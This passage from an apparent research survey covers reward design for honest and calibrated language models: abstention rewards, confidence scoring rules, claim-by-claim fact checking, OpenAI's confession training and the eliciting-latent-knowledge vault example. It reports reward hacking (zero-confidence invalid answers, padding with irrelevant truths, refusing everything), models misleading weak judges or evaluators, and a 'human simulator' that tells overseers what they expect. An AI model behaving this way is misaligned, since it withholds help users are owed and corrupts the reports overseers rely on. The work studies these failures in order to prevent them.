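| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 0.1% → 36.8% | 52% → 70% |

Errors fell by 29 to 58 points, but correct answers also fell by 6 to 10 points. Wei and colleagues say that their method also improves accuracy, but average accuracy rose above that of the untrained models only for Llama when it was given documents.

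The models trained only on CRAG questions, and their caution only partly carried over to other questions. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, wrong answers still outnumbered right ones in all four cases, so the models would have scored higher by always abstaining. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama with documents abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

Llama still answered nearly all grade-school maths problems, however. It abstained on 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. A version trained by SFT to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times in a row abstained on 91% of the same problems and got only 2.4% right.

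### How much should "I don't know" earn?

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward for two smaller models on questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". Both studies kept the rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

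| Payment for abstaining | Answering pays above | Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | Granite 3.3 2B, medical exam | Qwen3 4B, medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58 / 27 / 15 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | – | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 57 / 19 / 24 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | – | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51 / 16 / 34 | – | – |

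The first row for the exam questions matches what the formula predicts. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, the same as abstaining, so a model never gains by abstaining.

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 made Llama abstain on about another 10% of the questions. Right answers fell by 6 percentage points and wrong answers by 4, so roughly 63% of the additional answers it withheld would have been right. That lies between the two thresholds, as it should. But a user who would want an answer with a 63% chance of being right would find these refusals unnecessary.

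The best reward for abstaining depends on how much the developer values an abstention. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong ones, the same score that a reward of 0 trains for. If each abstention counted for half a point, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Granite's results show how rewarding "I don't know" can produce a model that refuses everything. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right, so answering all of them would have given it a slightly negative average reward. With a reward of 0.3 for each refusal, refusing everything averages 0.30. The selective behaviour in the row above, 15% right and 6% wrong, would have averaged only about 0.32, so learning which questions to answer would have added little. Once every sample in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and training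 can't make the model answer again. Refusing everything would have sacrificed more reward for Qwen, which started at 67.5% right.

Granite failed in the opposite way on open-ended maths problems. It said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and it never abstained afterwards. SFT on data with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", followed by reinforcement learning, raised abstention to 39%. But this model got only 35% of the problems right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone. Jha and colleagues tested on about 100 questions, so the individual percentages could be off by about 10 points, though Granite's change is far larger.

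### Paying for an honest number

An abstention tells the user only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: a model gets the best score on average by stating its true chance of being right.

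If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 0.6, its reward is 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If the model states a confidence of 1 instead, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.20. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.60 whatever confidence the model states.

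In general, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The second part is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, p, so the highest expected reward is p². With confidence stated accurately, the answer more likely to be right therefore always earns a higher expected reward. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, which is less than it would expect from an honest attempt with some chance of success.

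But the incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the best reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With the plain reward, either improvement adds 0.10.

### Does RLCR work?

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason for doubt. The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science. AUC again measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

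| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUC | Other questions: accuracy / ECE / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Plain reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

After training with the plain reward, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUC was 0.50, which means it claimed near certainty about everything. RLCR almost removed the miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. It also did better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's answers. After training on maths, the second model was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones in maths (AUC 0.78 against 0.67), but not in other subjects.

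RLCR also asks the model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, so the prompt might explain part of the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the model trained with the plain reward and removing it from the RLCR model. Adding it lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

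They also trained a model that received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Doubling these values and subtracting 1 gives Wei and colleagues' reward, so the two are equivalent. When prompted to answer everything and state its confidence, this model had an ECE of 0.31. Training a model to recognise whether its chance of being right is above 50% doesn't teach it to distinguish 60% from 90%.

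### Rewards that a model can game

Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier score. For an answer with stated confidence q, the logarithmic score is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. Stating the true chance of being right is still best, but a doubtful answer loses more through the score, on average, than it gains from being correct. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every row.

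| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence only if the model's chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed the problem with a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from a random source with five outcomes and must predict the next, so it can seldom be confident. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give the invalid answer "−1" with zero confidence almost every time. It was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy, compared with 34.4% for the model trained with RLCR.

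The prompt had suggested this loophole by telling the model that it could answer −1 with zero confidence if really unsure. On HotpotQA, where the prompt made no such suggestion, the logarithmic score gave 59.5% accuracy, not far below RLCR's. A model may therefore fail to find a loophole in its reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have no such loophole. (This is not the Tan who studied majority votes.) Let f(c) be the payment for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the payment for a wrong one. A reward can't be gamed if and only if

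- f′(c) = k(c) · (1 − c) and g′(c) = −k(c) · c, for some k(c) that is never negative;
- f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence.

The first condition rewards honesty. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p, the expected gain from raising it slightly, p · f′(p), exactly offsets the expected loss, (1 − p) · g′(p). The second condition rewards accuracy. The best attainable reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and since f never falls and g never rises, it is enough that f is at least as high as g at zero confidence. RLCR barely meets this requirement, because f and g are both 0 there. Doubling the Brier term lowers f to −1 at that point and the logarithmic score lowers it to minus infinity, so neither meets the requirement.

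Tan and colleagues also show how these rewards relate to Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. If the threshold t is drawn at random for each question, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, then the average score over thresholds is a reward that the model can't expect to increase by misstating its confidence. RLCR is the case in which low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with density 2(1 − t), so it trains a model for all levels of caution at once. A right answer stated at 60% confidence earns a point at every threshold below 60%. Those thresholds are drawn 84% of the time, which gives the 0.84 in the earlier example.

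Researchers tested whether models exploit the loopholes. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions with two of the sources removed at random. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

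The model was most likely to give up on hard questions, where the loophole increases the reward most. When no sources were missing, accuracy hardly fell under any of these rewards, consistent with Damani and colleagues' result.

The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the experiment counts as an error but a user might call honest. With the Brier term doubled, this earns a higher expected reward than attempting an answer whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, just as abstaining does under TruthRL. But the result was clearly harmful on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. Both gameable rewards cut accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, although the model trained on correctness alone got 53% of the easiest problems right.

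Even when a reward meets the conditions that make honesty and accuracy the best strategy, training may not find that strategy. If every threshold is equally likely, the reward penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.08 and stating 40% lowers it by 0.04, whereas RLCR lowers it by 0.04 for either. This asymmetry should suit a developer who fears overconfidence more than timidity, and in most of the experiments such rewards did make models less overconfident. But on DeepMath, the reward with equally likely thresholds reduced accuracy from 39–53% to 23–33%.

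### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward such as RLCR makes learning harder. In their proof, they treat confidence as a fixed feature of each response and assume that confident responses are more often right. Under these assumptions, an overconfident model can lower its average confidence only by giving fewer confident responses, which lowers its accuracy.

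In RLCR, a model can change its stated confidence without changing its answer, so the aims of answering correctly and stating accurate confidence don't have to conflict. They can still interfere during training. Suppose a model answers a question correctly twice, stating 90% confidence once and 50% the other time. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.75. Because the second reward is below the pair's average, the update makes that whole response less likely, including its correct reasoning.

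Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, prevents this by giving the reasoning and the confidence statement separate rewards, each applied only to its own part of the text. The confidence reward also uses the share of right answers in the group. If five of eight samples are right, that share gives a target of 62.5%, which is steadier than a single outcome of 0 or 1. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B became as accurate with DCPO as with the plain reward and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

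Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler separation. They took a model already trained with the plain reward and then rewarded only its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. Its accuracy matched RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.69. They suggest that the already trained model was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and to estimate confidence together helps. DCPO trains both together, so its results may be compatible with theirs.

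*RL-ARC* takes the opposite approach and adds to the combined reward. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence in the answer (q) and its confidence in the reasoning (s). They subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

λ₁ · (q − s)² if the answer is right, λ₂ · s² if it is wrong.

The penalty is meant to stop a model from stating high confidence in an answer when its confidence in the reasoning is low. But it also rewards understatement. With both weights at 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 54%. The full reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule, though the understatement may offset the overconfidence models usually show on unfamiliar questions.

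### Several answers at once

A single confidence doesn't show what else might be true. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions, their model could be highly confident in two contradictory answers when it gave them in separate attempts. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who coughs up blood, for example, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is

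number of right answers − average of (q − correct)² over the answers.

If a question has only one right answer, the format rules also require the confidences to add up to no more than 1.

The table compares this method with ordinary RLCR sampled several times. In the medical cases, more than one diagnosis can count as correct.

| Task | Right answers per set: RLCR → several answers | Accuracy of one chosen answer |
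|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% |

The sets contained more correct answers on every task, but in medicine the first diagnosis on the list was correct less often than a single answer from ordinary RLCR. The reward does not encourage the model to put its best answer first. The method would be more useful to a doctor who wants to know what to rule out than to a user who will read only the first line. Generating three diagnoses as a set took about 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses.

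### The cost in accuracy and the test of unfamiliar questions

Lee and Lee compared RL-ARC and RLCR with the plain reward on three models trained on maths. The table also includes Damani and colleagues' two main experiments. Accuracy changes are in percentage points relative to the plain reward.

| Method and model | Training data | Accuracy, familiar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier score, unfamiliar |
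|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | HotpotQA | −0.9 | +2.3 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Damani and colleagues) | Maths | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.28 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B (Lee and Lee) | Maths | −2.0 | −1.6 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, Qwen3 8B | Maths | −0.6 | +3.8 | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.26 |
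| RL-ARC, Qwen3 8B | Maths | −0.5 | +4.4 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.23 |
| RLCR, Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | −7.4 | +1.7 | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0.30 |
| RL-ARC, Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | −2.8 | +2.8 | 0.53 → 0.19 | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 7 points. Damani and colleagues' claim that calibration can improve without a loss of accuracy therefore holds for their models but not for all models. RL-ARC lost less accuracy than RLCR in all three comparisons. On unfamiliar questions, both methods usually did as well as the plain reward or better.

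Both methods also cut ECE on unfamiliar questions by roughly half or more. But the Brier scores show that the models still express too little doubt. Only two of the eight clearly beat 0.25, the score a model would get on any set of questions by stating 50% confidence in every answer. RL-ARC also lowered ECE with little or no improvement in AUC, which stayed at 0.54 for Qwen2.5 and 0.64 for Llama and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3. Outside the subjects they trained on, these models had mostly learned to state lower confidence, and had learned much less about which of their answers to doubt.

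## What does truth-based training reward when there is no answer key?

The rewards for truth described so far compare a short answer with an answer key. A request such as "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma" has no key, because many different answers would be good and each would make dozens of claims. A professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes to check one biography, at a cost of about $4, according to figures cited in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of answers, so researchers have automated the checking.

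### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Most automatic methods work in the same way:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris".
2. A search program retrieves text about each claim. FActScore, a method from 2023, uses Wikipedia, and VeriScore, from 2024, uses web search results.
3. A language model decides whether the retrieved text supports each claim.
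4. The score is S/T, the number of supported claims divided by the total.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They sampled several answers to each prompt, marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and ran DPO on the pairs. They also tried a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, so it measured self-consistency on individual claims.

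The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer, and the share of claims that were wrong.

| Model and task | SFT only | Trained on FActScore | Trained on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 (43%) | 14.8 / 3.8 (19%) | 10.6 / 2.9 (22%) |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 (37%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (29%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (36%) |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 (30%) | 17.1 / 2.0 (11%) | 11.3 / 2.1 (15%) |
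| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 (37%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (22%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (30%) |

Training on FActScore cut the error rate by 56 to 65% on biographies and 21 to 41% on medical questions, and the models gave slightly more correct facts. Training on confidence cut the error rate by about half on biographies but by only 3 to 19% on medical questions. In three of the four cases, the model trained on confidence also gave fewer correct facts, so part of its improvement came from making fewer claims.

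Human raters judged 58% of the facts in Llama 1's biographies correct before the model was trained on FActScore and 85% afterwards. This makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. But Tian and colleagues told the raters which Wikipedia article to use, so the raters couldn't detect errors in Wikipedia itself.

### Support, detail and relevance

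DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new ones, so it has more chances to find weaknesses in the score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), found two such weaknesses. A model can raise S/T by giving only the few facts it is sure of, or by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

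Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The extra 1 in the first part avoids division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. One true claim on its own earns 0.50, while ten true claims earn 0.91. The second part rewards detail. The third part uses the untrained model as a judge to catch irrelevant answers. A faster version of VeriScore made it practical for training, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

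They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights on the three parts. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
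| Support and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version that scored best on factual support and detail had the worst win rate. It padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the support reward lowered support by less than 2 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. DPO on answers chosen by VeriScore reached almost the same level of support, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

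The relevance bonus can prevent only moderate padding. An answer with 7 supported claims out of 10 earns 0.64 for support. Adding three irrelevant truths would raise that to 0.71, a gain smaller than the 0.1 bonus the answer might lose. Adding thirty would raise it to 0.90, which would more than make up for losing the bonus. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes the same problem when the penalty is based on the share of false claims, and weights claims differently so that trivial truths can't dilute serious errors.

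Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of this kind, including the Meta reward, but fully reproduced none of them. With the Meta reward, the share of supported claims rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell on both. This run used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters, so it can't refute the original result. It does confirm the weakness, since 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims.

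More generally, changing the source of evidence or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured support by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Amatya and colleagues also found that FLAME, an earlier method that applies DPO to factual support, made biographies more accurate but, contrary to its developers' claim, didn't preserve helpfulness.

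### Pass or fail for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, avoid partial credit. (Tong Chen led this study, and Xilun Chen the one at Meta.) A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and

reward = 1 if it finds no contradiction, 0 otherwise.

The table compares this with rewarding the share of supported claims, using four possible answers to the question about Leon Wildes. We assume the retrieved pages contradict every false claim.

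| Answer | S/T | S/(T + 1) | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography with 7 of 10 claims right | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One true claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One true claim and 30 truths about immigration law | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 1 |

A pass-or-fail reward gives nothing extra for padding, and every added claim brings a risk of error. A refusal always passes, so under the formula given earlier for when an answer is worth giving, the model would have to be certain before answering. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from refusing everything.

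The results for Qwen3 8B were nevertheless good. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers, as judged by a language model.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

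After training with the pass-or-fail reward, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it dropped were mostly errors. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model abstained 55% of the time, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 22% to 40%. When told to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge.

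This selectivity depended on the KL penalty. In one experiment, a penalty weight of 0.001 let the model earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers, while a weight of 0.003 prevented this. Tong Chen and colleagues also say they stopped training when any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the comparison may have treated the two rewards differently. As they describe it, their VeriScore reward also lacked the relevance bonus that had solved much the same problem at Meta.

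A reward that checks only for contradictions does not penalize true claims that the search failed to cover, but it also does not penalize an invented birthday if no retrieved page gives the real one. False claims about obscure facts, which base models are most likely to invent, are therefore the hardest for this reward to catch.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, address the incentive to say less by adding a checklist for every question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a good answer must or may cover, and a third model merges the lists. Coverage C runs from 0 to 1. Required points make up 0.8 of it, and optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones. Their best-balanced reward is

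reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · R,

where G is 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

Suppose a cautious answer is certain to be fully supported but covers only one of five required points, which earns it 0.56, ignoring R. A complete answer earns 0.40 if it contains an error and 0.90 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice whenever it has at least a one-in-three chance of being error-free. If G were the only reward, the cautious answer would always be at least as good.

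Wang and colleagues kept the starting model and prompts the same and changed only the reward. Each cell gives the share of fully supported answers, the checklist coverage, and the win rate in creative writing against a fixed model.

| Reward | Qwen3 4B | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21% / 46% / 21% | 21% / 36% / 5% |
| Support only | 41% / 33% / 11% | 51% / 16% / 2% |
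| Support, detail and relevance | 31% / 42% / 21% | 50% / 22% / 2% |
| Checklist only | 10% / 55% / 38% | 15% / 53% / 6% |
| Support and checklist | 26% / 48% / 18% | 50% / 46% / 3% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% / 50% / 29% | 38% / 46% / 6% |

Rewarding support alone taught both models to say less, and it also hurt their creative writing, which has no facts to check. Rewarding the checklist alone made the models cover more points but also make more unsupported statements. Only the three-part reward improved both models over their untrained versions on support and on both tests outside the training topics. For factual questions, though, the version without relevance looks better on Llama, with the same coverage and 50% of answers fully supported instead of 38%.

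Even with the best-balanced reward, most answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence. When the models wrote biographies from memory, almost none were fully supported under any reward. A checklist makes a model attempt more, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. The same procedure also produced the checklists for both training and testing, so any point that the models writing them left out or got wrong would distort both.

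### Paying for a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model answers and then writes a report called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and what it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

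Suppose an answer earns 1 point because it looks right, although the model took a forbidden shortcut. If one reward covered both the answer and any admission, the model could lose that point by admitting the shortcut. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns another for the admission. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the informer also keeps the proceeds of the crime.

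OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported.

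In another experiment, OpenAI trained both the answers and the confessions against a weak judge that the model could fool. The weak judge rated the answers higher as training went on, while a stronger judge rated them lower. The confessions became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. Confessing was apparently an easier way to satisfy the judge than inventing a convincing excuse.

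Almost all the failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This limits how much confessions can help with hallucination. A model can admit that it guessed a birthday, but it can't admit that a date is wrong if it believes the date is correct. OpenAI also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and that the experiments were small.

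### Whose truth does the label record?

All these rewards rely on labels from a person, a web page or another model. When a label is wrong, the model gets more reward for repeating the error than for telling the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary vault to explain a deeper problem that remains even if every label is right.

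An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers also want it to answer questions, so they train it on cases where people watching the camera can be certain what happened. Two strategies would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond still in the room?"

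| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a robber takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| Later: a robber takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two strategies agree on every training example and have the same loss, so the training data can't determine which one the model learns. They differ only when the system has information that people can't see, which is when an honest answer matters most. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a perfect translator matches 990 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same reasoning to a language model that answers questions.

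If the checker uses retrieved evidence, the simulator would predict what the checker will find. Suppose a model was trained on court records showing that a popular account of a trial is wrong, but the checker retrieves only pages that repeat the account. The model would then be rewarded for repeating the account too. A model may also learn to mislead a checker that lacks access to the relevant facts, as Wen and colleagues' models did with human evaluators.

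Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one possible case where it fails. Their argument shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that models usually learn to simulate their judges. It also applies most strongly to systems that know more than their checkers. An 8-billion-parameter model writing about people on Wikipedia usually knows less about them than their pages contain, so the accuracy of those pages is a bigger concern.

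### How far do the replies reach?

Honesty may simply generalise from easy questions to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, because the most natural way for a model to answer questions about a situation it already understands may be to put that understanding into words. But nothing in the training data favours this outcome over the alternative.

Better labels would help up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who never thinks of that flaw will get the answer wrong, and so will a model that imitates that observer. But a model could imitate an ideal observer who checks all 100 flaws. That model would match every label and still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

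AI assistants could help people understand more, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. This would expose a model that only simulates what people would conclude without such help. Christiano and colleagues reply that training may teach a model things faster than assistants can explain them. A network might learn to predict how proteins fold with far less compute than one that can also explain why. They also consider searching directly for the model of the world that would let people predict best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

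Another option is to change the training objective to favour the translator. One proposal rewards answers that vary with the system's internal state, since a simulator responds only to what people can see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would find possible. Internal Coherence Maximization needs no human labels, but a coherent set of labels may reflect something other than the truth.

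Experiments with confessions give some reason for optimism, because the model became more honest even though it could have fooled the judge. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent lie. This may not hold when the judge firmly believes something false, because the model then only has to agree. OpenAI was also able to measure honesty only in cases where its stronger evaluator could recognise a violation.

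Checkers can also be made less likely to accept text just because it sounds plausible. *MARCH* (2026) does this by giving several cooperating models different information, so that claims are checked against evidence. The evidence still limits what the checkers can establish, and *MARCH* notes that expert labels are scarce in specialised fields.

Mechanical checks depend least on the labeller's beliefs. A program can verify a calculation or run code to see whether it passes its tests. Xilun Chen and colleagues point out that no comparable procedure exists for long factual answers. Even in programming, the check covers only what somebody thought to test, which is why one of Wen and colleagues' faulty programs was wrong even though its evaluator accepted it. A developer who trains on checkable tasks and expects truthful answers elsewhere is again relying on generalisation from easy questions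 to hard ones. So far, RLCR's calibration has carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects, and researchers had an answer key even for those.
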